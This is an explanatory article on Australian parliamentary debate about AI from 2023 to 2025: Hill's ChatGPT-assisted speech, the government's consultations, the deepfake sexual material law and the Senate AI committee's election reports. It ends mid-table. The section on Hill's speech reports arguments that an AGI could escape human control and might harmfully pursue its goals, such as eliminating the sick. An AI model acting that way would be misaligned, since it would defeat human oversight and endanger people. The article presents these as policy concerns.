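# Artificial intelligence in the Australian federal parliament, 2023 to 2025

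## The first debates on AI, 2023 to early 2024

The Australian federal parliament began debating advanced AI in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Over the next three years, members gave speeches about it, held inquiries, questioned ministers and passed a criminal law on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). The government consulted the public on wider regulation, but parliament had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025.

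### Parliament and its committees

A government in Australia needs a majority in the House of Representatives, which in 2023 had 151 members, each elected from a single district. The Senate has 76 members, most of whom represent the six states in equal numbers. A bill must pass both houses to become law. At the election of May 2022, the Labor Party under Anthony Albanese won 77 House seats but held only 26 in the Senate. Labor could carry or defeat any motion in the House, but in the Senate it needed votes from either the opposition Coalition (an alliance of the Liberal and National parties) or the crossbench (the Greens, small parties and independents outside both sides). The Senate may not amend the main money bills, but it can reject any bill and can set up inquiries that the government does not want.

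Members who are not ministers may introduce bills, with up to ten minutes to present each, according to a Parliament of Australia digest of House procedure, though few such bills pass without government support. More often they move motions. A Selection Committee decides which motions the House will hear and for how long. It met privately on 20 June 2023, for example, to set the timetable for a Monday six weeks later, according to Hansard, the official transcript, as republished by the website OpenAustralia (2023). A private member's motion puts an opinion on record but binds nobody, and time often runs out before a vote. Many of these debates take place in the Federation Chamber, a second debating room for less contested business, where members cannot hold a formal vote.

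Committees have more time and include members from several parties. They take written submissions, question witnesses and publish reports. Members who disagree with a report may attach a dissenting report, and others may attach additional comments. Standing committees last as long as the parliament does, while select committees are temporary and inquire into one subject. A joint committee has members from both houses and needs the consent of both. Senators also question ministers and officials about spending and administration at regular hearings known as Senate estimates. Committees cannot order the government to act. The government answers their reports in writing, and the House expects each answer within six months.

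The House education committee began an inquiry into generative AI in education in May 2023 and reported in August 2024 with 25 recommendations. The Australian Government (2026) replied twenty months later, in April 2026. It supported one recommendation, for full funding of schools under the national formula, and "noted" the other 24, which does not commit it to any action. Federal and state education ministers had agreed in February 2023 to write a framework for generative AI in schools, and they released it that December, eight months before the committee reported.

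### Julian Hill's speech of 6 February 2023

Julian Hill, a Labor backbencher from Melbourne, also began with schools. New South Wales and Queensland had already banned ChatGPT from their classrooms when he spoke in the House. Hill (2023) read out a few sentences on students who cheat in exams with AI, then told the House that no human had written them. The night before, he had asked ChatGPT for a 90-second summary of recent media reports on the cheating and why it worried teachers. He then turned to the benefits and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to match human abilities across most kinds of task, and again said he had used ChatGPT. As printed in the Taipei Times, that prompt asked for a two-minute account of "risks and benefits to Australia from artificial general intelligence". The newspaper reported that the speech was believed to be the first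 in the parliament partly written by ChatGPT. Intermedium (2023), a news service on government technology, counted two backbenchers who used the chatbot for speeches that day.

The trick showed that the chatbot's prose could pass for an ordinary parliamentary speech. ChatGPT's passage on AGI covered job losses, bias in hiring and lending, uncertainty over who is responsible when a machine causes harm, and malicious uses such as cyberattacks and disinformation. All of these were already problems with the far narrower systems of early 2023. Only Hill's own part of the speech raised the idea that people might lose control of an AGI, and he did not remark on the difference.

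Hill sorted the plausible risks into "the disruptive, the catastrophic and the existential". He called the first two real and easy to imagine, but did not define them or say where one becomes the other. He defined existential risks as events that would wipe out intelligent life on earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He granted that the word "existential" sounds alarmist. He told the House that researchers who study such dangers look at asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics, and that AGI was "increasingly topping their list of worries".

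Hill argued that an AGI might come to surpass human intelligence and could do humanity great harm if its goals and motivations differed from those of humans. If people managed to control AGI before an "intelligence explosion", the gains in science and the economy would be enormous, but the researchers he had in mind thought such control unlikely. They also feared that a malevolent actor might use AGI for mass destruction. Hill acknowledged that optimists doubted all this. He replied that AI was developing quickly, pointing to the new and much better version of ChatGPT that was on its way, and compared the issue to climate change, on which the world had been slow to start acting together.

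Hill said he had spoken with leading researchers over the summer and was drawing the rest of his remarks from an article by Wim Naudé, an economist, and Otto Barten, who runs a Dutch organisation concerned with existential risk. His wording closely follows *Artificial General Intelligence*, on the OECD's AI policy website, which appears to be the article he meant. He took from it the definition of existential risk, the list of other dangers, the intelligence explosion, the "unlikelihood" of control, the malevolent actor, and the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation and climate agreements.

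Hill left out the reasoning that connected these claims. Naudé and Barten describe an intelligence explosion, in which a system as clever as its makers could improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at producing the next, perhaps too fast for anyone to switch it off. They report that researchers have no agreed method for giving an AI human values, and that writing values directly into a system's objectives looks hazardous. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance that AI causes human extinction within a century. They also use the comparison with non-proliferation more narrowly than Hill, who left out its connection to hardware. They worry that cheaper hardware will one day let small teams build dangerous systems, that nobody could police so many developers, and that worldwide regulation of hardware might be the only remedy left. They suggest that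 negotiating such regulation could be as long and hard as negotiating the nuclear and climate treaties.

The article has no equivalent to the middle of the speech, where Hill described a benefit and a risk of AGI in one policy area after another. In his examples, an AGI might settle wars as a diplomat, but an enemy armed with one might conquer Australia. It might coordinate road traffic safely, but a hacker might take over every networked vehicle at once. Most of the risks he listed involve misuse or unequal access and don't depend on assumptions about an AGI's goals. The exception is in health care, where Hill imagined a system that "could rationally decide" to eliminate the sick and the old as the best way to reach its goals. This is an example of the control problem, in which a machine does what it was set to do, with monstrous results.

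The speech's case that AGI would escape control rested mainly on the authority of people Hill described as far cleverer than himself. He conceded that nobody knew whether or when AGI would arrive, but held that the size of the risk still warranted "a concerted, serious, urgent policy think", in that term of parliament and preferably that year. This could be a white paper (a formal statement of government policy), an expert inquiry, a parliamentary inquiry, a standing commission like the one on climate change, an international body that Australia would take the lead in assembling, or some mixture of these. It would examine how likely AGI was, what controls existed and whether they were sufficient. Hill proposed no rule for any company or system, so even someone who thought the danger remote could have supported him.

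### The motion of June 2023 and the Coalition's answers

Hill returned to the subject on 19 June 2023 with a private member's motion on AI in the Federation Chamber. In *Federation Chamber*, Jenny Ware (2023), the opposition Liberal member for Hughes in Sydney's south, commended the motion and agreed with most of Hill's remarks, in particular that "parliamentarians must do more around artificial intelligence". She also argued that AI was as significant as the Industrial Revolution, that public comment focused too much on its risks, and that Australians should embrace it.

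Ware complained that Labor had no minister for the digital economy and that its latest budget held no new funds for AI, only about $20 million a year for five years redirected from elsewhere in the industry portfolio. The government later put its AI spending in that budget at $75.7 million. By its own breakdown, nearly half of this was continued or existing funding: $34.5 million for graduate programs and $2.6 million from an earlier budget for the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the technology's use. The figures cover different periods, but they lend some support to her point about funding.

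She did not oppose regulation, and expected rules on the use of data, transparency and misinformation. She called privacy paramount and wanted training for people whose jobs AI displaces. But she wanted government to manage these challenges without using them "to stifle opportunity", and urged it to move quickly to avoid losing investment and growth. She neither accepted nor disputed Hill's February argument about control. Both agreed that parliament must do more, but they wanted it to do different things.

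Paul Fletcher, a Coalition frontbencher, made a similar argument on 7 August 2023 in the adjournment debate, when members may raise any subject at the end of a sitting day. In *Adjournment Debate*, Fletcher (2023) attributed the public's questions about AI partly to fear of the unknown. He accepted that the country had to look carefully at the technology's implications, and reminded the House that people already lived comfortably with AI in the recommendations they get from YouTube, Netflix and Spotify.

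Some in the Coalition were more worried. James McGrath, a senator from Queensland, thought AI could be among the greatest advances since the steam engine but also a severe threat to sovereignty, national security and jobs. He moved to set up a joint select committee on AI so that members of several parties could work out how to regulate it. Labor and the Greens voted the motion down, and McGrath accused them of sticking "their head in a bucket of sand". Hill had himself listed a parliamentary inquiry as an option. The Senate did not create a select committee on AI until March 2024.

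### The discussion paper, Bletchley and the interim response

The government preferred to begin with a consultation run by its own officials. On 1 June 2023 the industry department published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, and invited comment until 4 August. The department first considered whether existing law, including consumer, corporate, criminal, online safety, copyright and privacy law, gave enough protection. It proposed to regulate by risk, so that the duties attached to a system would increase with the harm it could do. It described high-risk AI as having impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave robot surgery and self-driving cars as examples. The paper excluded national security, and therefore much of what Hill had discussed in February.

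The department received 510 submissions, about a fifth of them from private individuals. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) summarises them. Almost all submitters wanted the government to act, and they broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies were not enough, but they disagreed about what the government should do. Industry groups wanted amendments to existing laws or guidance on them, while consumer and academic groups leaned towards new legislation or a dedicated AI Act like those the European Union, Canada and Korea were pursuing. Nearly all accepted the risk-based approach, which sorts uses of AI into categories, in principle. Some objected that a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, can be put to uses that nobody foresaw when it was categorised. Others warned that companies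 left to assess themselves would underestimate their own risks.

The first AI Safety Summit was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, between the consultation and the government's response. Australia signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. The declaration concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from abilities that nobody fully understands. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, later told a Senate committee that Australia had committed to develop policies (including ways to evaluate models and tools for safety research), support an international network of scientists working on frontier safety, and cooperate more closely with other nations. The Parliament of Australia's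 *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* reproduces this evidence. The declaration has no legal force, but it committed the government to a view of the danger much nearer to Hill's than to the one in the government's own discussion paper. Nine months earlier, Hill, then a backbencher, had felt obliged to apologise for sounding alarmist.

The government drew on both views in its interim response of 17 January 2024. Its central admission was that "existing laws do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". For example, a person rejected by a biased recruitment system might be able to sue under anti-discrimination law if they found out about the bias, but no general law required the developer to test for it beforehand. The government reasoned that a remedy may come too late when harm is hard or impossible to reverse. It therefore promised to consult on mandatory guardrails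 for high-risk uses, covering testing, transparency and accountability. These might include independent tests before and after release, public reports on a model's limits and training data, and a named person responsible for safety. Low-risk uses were to continue "largely unimpeded". The government also recognised a need to consider specific obligations for frontier models, and listed "substantial risks to humanity" among the matters on which it would work with other countries.

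The promise is firmer early in the document, where the government's immediate focus is on "what" mandatory safeguards are appropriate, than later, where it is on "whether" they are appropriate at all. The steps the government took at once were softer. The National AI Centre would write a voluntary safety standard for business, officials would discuss voluntary labelling of AI-generated material with industry, and a temporary AI Expert Group would advise on the guardrails. Many submissions had asked for a permanent advisory body, which the government left for possible consideration later. The minister for industry and science, Ed Husic, named the group's twelve members in February 2024.

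Researchers who had surveyed Australians on AI thought the plan was too timid for the public. The University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* reported that people would rather have the government prevent dangerous and catastrophic outcomes than spread AI's benefits to everyone. It recommended a dedicated regulator, independent audits and a laboratory able to examine the most advanced systems. Two-thirds of respondents would have backed a six-month pause in AI development. Survey answers like these show people's stated preferences but are weaker evidence of how much growth or convenience they would give up.

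The Coalition made different criticisms. David Coleman, its communications spokesman, dismissed the response as a "vanilla booklet" whose big idea was another advisory committee. In *Albanese Government's Wasted Year on AI, Still No Timetable For Action*, Coleman also objected that the government had done nothing to stop AI developers from plundering Australian content without payment. His criticism of the committee was a little unfair, since its experts were meant to help design guardrails that might become law, but he had a point about the timetable, because the government set no date for deciding on those guardrails. Coleman did not say which rules the Coalition would have written, and his party did not settle whether Labor was doing too little about AI or too much. On 12 February 2024, speaking to a Coalition motion on the digital economy that Ware had seconded, Fletcher (2024) accused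 a "union-friendly government" of trying to hold back technology. He also made light of its "lofty words" on cooperating with other countries over risk, and cited an Adelaide professor's count of only about 200 PhDs in the country focused on AI.

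## The 2024 law on sexual deepfakes

In mid-2024, while the government was still deciding what to require of AI developers, parliament took up the problem of sexual deepfakes. Free apps let anyone with a smartphone put a real person into a pornographic image, and nearly all the victims were women. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner (the federal regulator of online safety), told a Senate inquiry that explicit deepfakes had grown by as much as 550 per cent a year since 2019. That figure is implausible, since growth at that rate would mean more than ten thousand times as many by 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues* reports another estimate given to the inquiry, that the number was doubling every six months.

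The government promised a law in May 2024, after the prime minister met state and territory leaders about violence against women. The attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, introduced the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill on 5 June. The Coalition agreed that sharing sexual deepfakes should be a crime, but thought existing law already made it one.

### The gap in the old offence

For about twenty years the federal criminal code had made it an offence to use a "carriage service", in practice the phone or the internet, to menace, harass or cause offence. In 2018 the Coalition government, with Labor's support, added a more serious offence for doing so by sending "private sexual material". By 2024 this carried up to six years in prison. It applied only if the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy, as the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's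 *Introduction* (2024) explains.

The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who runs federal criminal cases, thought many deepfakes failed this test. If someone put a woman's face on a performer in a publicly available pornographic video, the prosecutors argued, no expectation of privacy attached to the face, so the result generally fell outside the offence. If the offender instead took a sexual image that the victim had shared in confidence and altered it to show another act, the offence applied because the original was private. The law therefore depended on where the offender had found the source material, which has little to do with how much the fake hurts the victim.

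Paul Fletcher, speaking for the Coalition in the House on 25 June, said this made no sense. In *Second Reading Speech* (Fletcher, 2024), he read out the official explanation of the 2018 law, which used almost the same example, a face from an innocuous photo moved onto another person's body in a sexual pose. The explanation said the words "appears to depict" were there to catch such fakes. Fletcher added that the Privacy Act already protects facial images, that the government had no evidence of the old law failing, and that a short clause could have removed any doubt. Paul Scarr, a Coalition senator and deputy chair of the committee that examined the bill, also asked in *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr* what purpose "appears to depict" had if not to cover the prosecutors' first case.

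The 2018 explanation is good evidence of what parliament had intended. But the words it relied on only establish that a fake can count as a depiction, and the law also required privacy. The prosecutors' second example partly answers Scarr's question, since those words still had some effect when the picture had been private before it was altered. Scarr presumed that no court had ruled on this. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, agreed that the 2018 offence might not cover deepfakes, but thought the older offence of menacing, harassing or causing offence probably would. The gap was therefore narrower than some supporters of the bill implied.

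### What the Act prohibits

The bill repealed the 2018 offence and replaced the test of privacy with one of consent. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* (2024), a person commits the new offence if:

- they use a carriage service to transmit material of another person, which includes publishing, advertising or making it available;
- the other person is, or appears to be, at least 18;
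- the material shows, or appears to show, that person in a sexual pose or sexual activity, their sexual organs or anal region, or a woman's breasts; and
- they know that the person does not consent to the transmission, or are reckless about it.

Under the Act, recklessness includes giving no thought to consent. The Act covers genuine material, such as "revenge porn" (images shared to hurt a former partner, for example), as well as deepfakes and other material made or altered with technology. It applies to anything transmitted after the law commenced, even if the image was made earlier.

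The Act makes four exceptions. A person may transmit the material to help enforce or investigate a breach of the law, for court or tribunal proceedings, or for a genuine medical or scientific purpose. The fourth exception covers any transmission a reasonable person would consider acceptable, given the content, the circumstances, the vulnerability of the person shown, their relationship to the sender and the effect on their privacy.

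The maximum penalty is six years in prison, or seven for either of two aggravated forms of the offence. One applies if courts have already made three or more civil penalty orders against the person under the Online Safety Act for posting intimate images without consent or ignoring certain removal notices. The other applies if the person who shared the material was also responsible for creating or altering it.

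Creation therefore matters only if the offender goes on to share the image, so someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it to themselves does not break this law. Several speeches blurred the distinction. Kate Chaney, the independent member for Curtin, told the House that the amendments prohibited both creating and sharing such material. Labor's Kate Thwaites quoted the criminologist Asher Flynn, who had written that the laws would address a gap in which creating sexual deepfakes was legal everywhere in Australia except Victoria. The federal Act did not close that gap. Images of anyone under 18 fell under separate child abuse provisions, which already covered material made with AI.

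### The House debate and the Senate inquiry

Dreyfus (2024), in *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, gave little space to the legal problem. He called the sharing of such images "degrading, humiliating and dehumanising for victims" and said a consent model would better cover both real and artificial material. Fletcher said the Coalition would not oppose the bill but wanted it closely scrutinised. Chaney (2024), under the same title, supported the bill as one part of a response that should also make online platforms detect and remove deepfakes. She pointed out that a misleading fake costs far less to make than to have taken down. The government had amended its expectations of online services in May 2024 to mention deepfakes, but she thought that only requiring companies to explain what they were doing was too weak.

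On 27 June, the Senate sent the bill's provisions to the Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee and gave it six weeks to report. The House passed the bill on 3 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*. The committee received 35 submissions and held one public hearing, on 23 July. The Law Council's submission arrived a week after the hearing, so senators could not question the council about it there. Google and TikTok made written submissions, but the committee was disappointed by how little the technology companies took part.

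Another Senate committee, the Scrutiny of Bills Committee, checks all bills for their effect on personal rights. It worried that, with the privacy test removed, the offence might cover things nobody meant to punish, such as non-sexual nudity. For example, a tourist who posts a beach photo with a topless sunbather in it, without considering whether she would mind, meets every element of the offence. The Attorney-General's Department answered that the reasonable-person exception prevents such results. The Law Council objected that the offence could still cover "a wide range of innocuous conduct" and leave police and prosecutors to decide what was really criminal. It wanted community standards to be part of the offence itself, as they are in Victoria, rather than an exception to it, so that the prosecution would have to prove a breach of them.

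The Scrutiny of Bills committee also objected that the bill reversed the evidential burden. A defendant who relies on an exception must first point to evidence that suggests a reasonable possibility that it applies, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Fletcher described a heavier burden to the House, saying defendants would have to show acceptability on the balance of probabilities. Even so, lawmakers are normally supposed to shift the burden only for facts that the defendant is peculiarly placed to know. What a reasonable person would accept is hardly such a fact, and the department's general reply that the exceptions made the offence proportionate did not address this. The committee was also concerned that the bill did not define "sexual pose", and the Act still does not. The 2018 law used the phrase too, but its tests of privacy and offensiveness had limited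 the phrase's reach.

The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance, a sex workers' organisation, objected more broadly that the bill was a reactive policy that punished offenders but did little to prevent abuse or help those harmed. They noted that state laws already covered much of the same conduct, and they thought the penalties excessive. The Law Council also had doubts about the penalties, because comparable state offences generally carried about three years. The Australian Human Rights Commission considered them appropriate to the harm. The offence that the bill replaced already carried a maximum of six years. Other witnesses argued that a criminal law can help prevent abuse by making clear that the conduct is wrong. Richie Hardcore, an educator who supported the bill, said that prosecution alone would not stop the abuse.

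One of the two aggravated offences, which required three previous civil penalty orders, seemed likely to be used very rarely. Inman Grant's office usually got images removed informally and rarely sought civil penalties, and she knew of nobody who had offended more than three times. Several groups wanted one previous order to be enough. The department defended the threshold of three, which was also the number in the old law, saying that three orders proved a continuing pattern.

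### Recommendations and the government's response

The committee reported on 8 August and made four recommendations. It recommended that the attorney-general review the three-order threshold after two years. It also wanted him to keep working with the states and territories on matching offences for creating sexual material without consent, and for threatening, without using a carriage service, to create or share it. The other two recommendations were that education ministers continue their work on respectful relationships in schools and that the Senate pass the bill urgently. The committee accepted that criminal law was "not the whole response" and urged a public education campaign, without formally recommending one.

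Scarr added three recommendations of his own. He asked the Senate to consider keeping the clearer features of the existing law and resolving only the doubt about deepfakes. He wanted senators to see the Scrutiny of Bills Committee's view of the attorney-general's reply before they voted, and he proposed an independent review of the whole law after two years.

The government accepted the committee's four recommendations but only "noted" Scarr's three, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*. It cited $83.5 million for education on consent and relationships, which partly answers the complaint about prevention. Its answer to Scarr's first proposal was weaker, because it explained that the new offence would apply to future technologies but not why a short amendment to the old one could not have done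 the same. On his second, it said that Dreyfus had given the Scrutiny of Bills Committee detailed advice and had heard nothing more.

### The Senate's close votes on consent

By August the bill was caught in what David Pocock, an independent senator for Canberra, called a "legislative logjam", Riotact reported. When the Senate finished with it on 21 August, most of the argument was about the word "consent". The bill made consent central to the offence but repealed the code's definition of it as "free and voluntary agreement". Michaelia Cash, who led for the Coalition, asked why. She gave the example of a victim who agrees to share a picture with one person, who then passes it on. Cash argued that defence lawyers would now have more reason to question the victim in court about exactly what she had agreed to, and that some victims might drop their cases to avoid this.

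Murray Watt, for the government, replied that the old definition had only helped decide whether material was offensive, which no longer mattered. He said courts would use the ordinary meaning of consent, which excludes agreement obtained by fear, force or deception, and that state evidence laws already gave some protection to victims of sexual offences. He conceded, though, that her point about cross-examination was "valid". Sexual assault services at the inquiry had also wanted a definition. The government said the old one was obsolete but never identified any harm in keeping one.

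Cash moved to restore the 2018 offence and add a provision on altered material. Under her amendment, a court deciding whether an image was private would have had to disregard any alteration. But the accompanying note said only that a face-swapped image "may" carry an expectation of privacy, so a court could still have decided that it did not. Fletcher's suggestion in the House, that the law declare such an expectation reasonable, would have prevented this more reliably. Cash's amendment failed by 30 votes to 31. Her second amendment, for a review of the new offences after two years, failed by the same margin. Pocock, Jacqui Lambie and One Nation voted with the Coalition both times, and the Greens voted with Labor, according to the Hansard republished by OpenAustralia.

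The Greens also had doubts. David Shoebridge said the bill did "a very, very small thing" and that police almost never enforced the existing offence. Women who complained to state police were told it was a federal matter, and federal police sent them back to the states. He and Pocock each tried to add a call for a ban on deepfakes in election campaigns, and each lost by 12 votes to 24. The Senate rejected by the same vote an amendment from the independent Lidia Thorpe to exempt offenders under 14. Federal criminal responsibility begins at ten, and Shoebridge said about 600 children aged 10 to 13 had spent time in detention in 2022–23. The government relied on prosecutors' discretion instead of an exemption. Federal police had told the inquiry that they had never charged anyone under 18 under the old law, which suggests the risk to children was small, though state police can also use the federal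 offence.

The bill then passed without amendment or a recorded vote. It received royal assent on 2 September and took effect the next day. On 12 September the government issued a fact sheet to help police apply the law, which partly addressed Shoebridge's complaint.

### Creation, threats and the later bills

Many witnesses had wanted the law to go further and make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, even without sharing it. Clare McGlynn, a law professor, and Rüya Tuna Toparlak compared this to voyeurism, which is a crime even if the victim never finds out and the offender never shows anyone the pictures. The department replied that the constitution limits the federal parliament's power to make criminal laws, and that the states usually deal with the creation of such images. The Senate rejected an amendment by Larissa Waters of the Greens by 12 votes to 23 after Watt gave the same reason.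 Two lawyers at the inquiry, Michael Bradley and Vinny Vijay, doubted that the limit was so strict. They argued that making an image with AI would itself require a carriage service, and so fall within federal power. Their argument is stronger for online apps than for software that runs on someone's own computer.

The new offence does not cover threats to share an image, because it applies only once someone has shared one. Inman Grant told the inquiry that sexual extortion was the form of image-based abuse people reported to her most often. Prosecutors could charge threats made by phone or online under the older offence of menacing or harassing, but not threats made face to face.

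Some states considered changing their own laws. In April 2025 a New South Wales parliamentary researcher, Tom Gotsis, found that the state did not prohibit creating sexual deepfakes of adults, and might not prohibit using one to threaten somebody in person or showing one to another person. The state government then proposed amendments to fix this, according to Mondaq's *The Offence of Producing or Distributing Deepfake Porn Without Consent in NSW*. The Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2025) records an April 2025 debate on a bill against creating, distributing and threatening to distribute deepfakes.

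The next federal proposals came from the crossbench. In 2025 Chaney introduced a bill aimed at the AI tools people use to make child abuse material, since the material itself was already illegal. Pocock's bill of the same year, which he called "My Face, My Rights", covered more than sexual images. In an interview carried by Dailymotion, he said it would establish in law that people own their face, voice and likeness. The bill would let victims complain to the eSafety Commissioner and seek damages, and would give the commissioner stronger powers to force the removal of harmful deepfakes. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

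## The Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI, 2024

The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024 to study the technology's uses and risks, foreign regulation, ways to foster a responsible local industry, threats to democracy and effects on the environment. Labor's Tony Sheldon chaired the six-member committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. Lisa Darmanin replaced Fatima Payman in Labor's other seat in July. The Parliament of Australia's *Members* page lists the others as the independent David Pocock and two Coalition senators, Linda Reynolds and James McGrath.

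The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings between May and September, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. It was due to report by 19 September. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could see whether generative AI affected the United States election on 5 November. In October 2024 the committee published an interim report on elections. The final report wrongly dates it to 2023.

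### Deepfakes in elections

Tom Rogers, the electoral commissioner, told the committee how campaigners abroad had used AI that year. Before a primary in New Hampshire, a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. In Indonesia, a deepfake of the dead former president Suharto endorsed his old party.

Australian law allowed much material of this kind. The Electoral Act requires political advertisements to carry an authorisation identifying who is responsible for them. It also forbids misleading people about how to cast a vote, but the courts have read that offence narrowly. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy* sets out evidence from Rogers that the Act does not regulate political content. A party could therefore publish a fake video of a rival announcing a policy the rival had never held, as long as the video carried the right authorisation, and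 the rival would have to go to court alone. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) also lacked the technical means to detect such fakes. Rogers did not want the job of judging political claims, because he saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality".

The committee thought it nearly certain that someone would try to spread AI disinformation at the next Australian election. One model for a response was South Korea, which had banned deepfakes in campaigning for the 90 days before its April 2024 election and found 388 breaches. Edward Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, said the Korean approach combined the law with money for the regulator to enforce it and close contact with social media companies so that they removed fakes quickly.

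The committee encouraged the government to consider a similar law, but not before the 2025 election, because it thought there was too little time to consult properly and win cross-party support. Nobody had worked out how to protect satire and educational uses, or who would enforce a ban if the AEC did not. A ban might also breach the implied freedom of political communication, which the High Court has found in the constitution and which limits laws that burden political debate.

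The Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024) therefore has five cautious recommendations. The government should:

- introduce voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling (ways to mark AI content and record its origin) before the 2025 election;
- review stronger measures, including mandatory codes and a ban during election periods, in time to legislate before the election after that;
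- make any such laws fit with its plans on high-risk AI, misinformation and truth in political advertising;
- apply its planned guardrails for high-risk AI to systems used in elections; and
- improve public understanding of AI, including among parliamentarians.

The committee recommended voluntary codes for 2025, although it doubted that they would ever be robust enough.

The Greens wanted a temporary ban on "unauthorised" AI videos of candidates. In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge proposed that the ban apply from the formal start of the election until the day after the vote, and that it expire when the new parliament began. Satire, fair criticism, news and legal proceedings would be exempt. He did not explain whose authorisation he meant. If he meant the kind required by the Electoral Act, the ban would not have covered the authorised fakes he was complaining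 about.

*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* went further and called for a ban on all generative AI in election material. Pocock argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without it and could hold one more. He called the ban consistent with South Korea's approach, but the Korean law covered deepfakes, while his ban would also have covered a harmless AI illustration on a leaflet. He also wanted a law on truth in political advertising and a requirement that parties disclose how they collect and use personal data.

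Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds argued in *Dissenting report* that voters should decide what is true and that no government body should censor political speech. They welcomed a review but would not support rushed restrictions, and they reserved their position on the voluntary codes until after the American election.

The committee found that AI appeared to have had no significant effect on the result of the American election, which gave McGrath and Reynolds some support. They concluded that the danger to Australia was probably not imminent, and now opposed the voluntary codes as well. The committee kept all five recommendations and pointed to fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats during the campaign. These did not involve AI, so they are better evidence for action on disinformation in general than for special rules on deepfakes.

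### The Electoral Communications Bill

On 18 November 2024, eight days before the final report, the government introduced a bill that covered both. It would have banned election advertisements that purported to be factual but were "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", including deepfakes. Advertisers would also have had to disclose when they had "substantially or entirely" created or modified material with digital technology, even if it misled nobody. Brookes reported in *Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026* that a 15-member panel under a retired judge would make first decisions within two days, and that courts could impose fines of up to $330,000. The bill exempted opinion, satire, art and professional news. The panel would have sat within the AEC but acted independently of it, which partly addressed Rogers's concern.

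The ban was not due to start until 2026, so it would not have applied to the 2025 election. Labor and the Coalition voted down a crossbench attempt to send the bill to a committee. McGrath and Reynolds objected that the bill did not define AI, so the duty to disclose might extend to predictive text and touched-up photographs. They argued that parties would then label everything to be safe. The words "substantially or entirely" should have excluded predictive text, but the senators were probably right that cautious parties would label too much, and voters learn nothing from a label that appears on every advertisement.

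The bill never came to a vote. It lapsed when parliament was dissolved on 28 March 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's page *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024). A companion bill on political donations and spending became law. The government had meanwhile dropped its misinformation bill, which had no prospect of passing the Senate. It still said it supported truth in political advertising, which Pocock called "the height of hypocrisy", according to AAP's *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned*. Australians voted in 2025 under the law Rogers had described. Browne (2025) reported that in July 2025 Pocock and two independent members of the House, Zali Steggall and Kate Chaney, introduced their own Electoral Communications Bill.

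### The proposals paper of September 2024

The committee's main recommendations answered a question the government had put to the public in early September 2024. Its interim response that January had promised consultation on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) now proposed ten. Developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, would have to:

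1. set up and publish a process that makes someone accountable for compliance;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system, and monitor it once it is in use;
5. make sure that people can oversee it and intervene;
6. tell users about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content;
7. give people affected by the system a way to challenge it;
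8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check; and
10. undergo an assessment to certify that they comply.

The department proposed two ways for AI to count as high-risk. The first depended on a system's intended and foreseeable uses. An organisation would consider possible harm to a person's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups, and to the economy, society, environment or rule of law. It would then weigh how severe, widespread and likely the harm was. Software that ranks job applicants might qualify because it could discriminate against women, while software that plans parcel deliveries would not.

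The second way covered the most capable general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses to foresee. The department asked whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models or only some, perhaps those trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ calculations. It proposed to deal with defence and national security separately.

The guardrails could become law in three ways. Under Option 1, parliament would add them to existing laws one field at a time. Under Option 2, a framework law would set common definitions and duties, and parliament would amend existing laws to apply them. Option 3, as the law firm Sparke Helmore summarised it, was a new AI Act for the whole economy, with an independent AI regulator. The consultation lasted one month. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October.

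### The final report and the case for an AI Act

The committee published its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) on 26 November. The table groups the report's 13 recommendations by subject, with McGrath and Reynolds's replies from a second *Dissenting report*.

| Subject | What the committee recommended | Coalition senators' reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI law (1–3) | A dedicated Act for high-risk AI; a definition based on principles and a list of examples; general-purpose models on that list | An Act only as a last resort; the list is redundant |
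| Local industry (4) | More support for Australian AI, including First Nations perspectives | Agreed that local capability is important |
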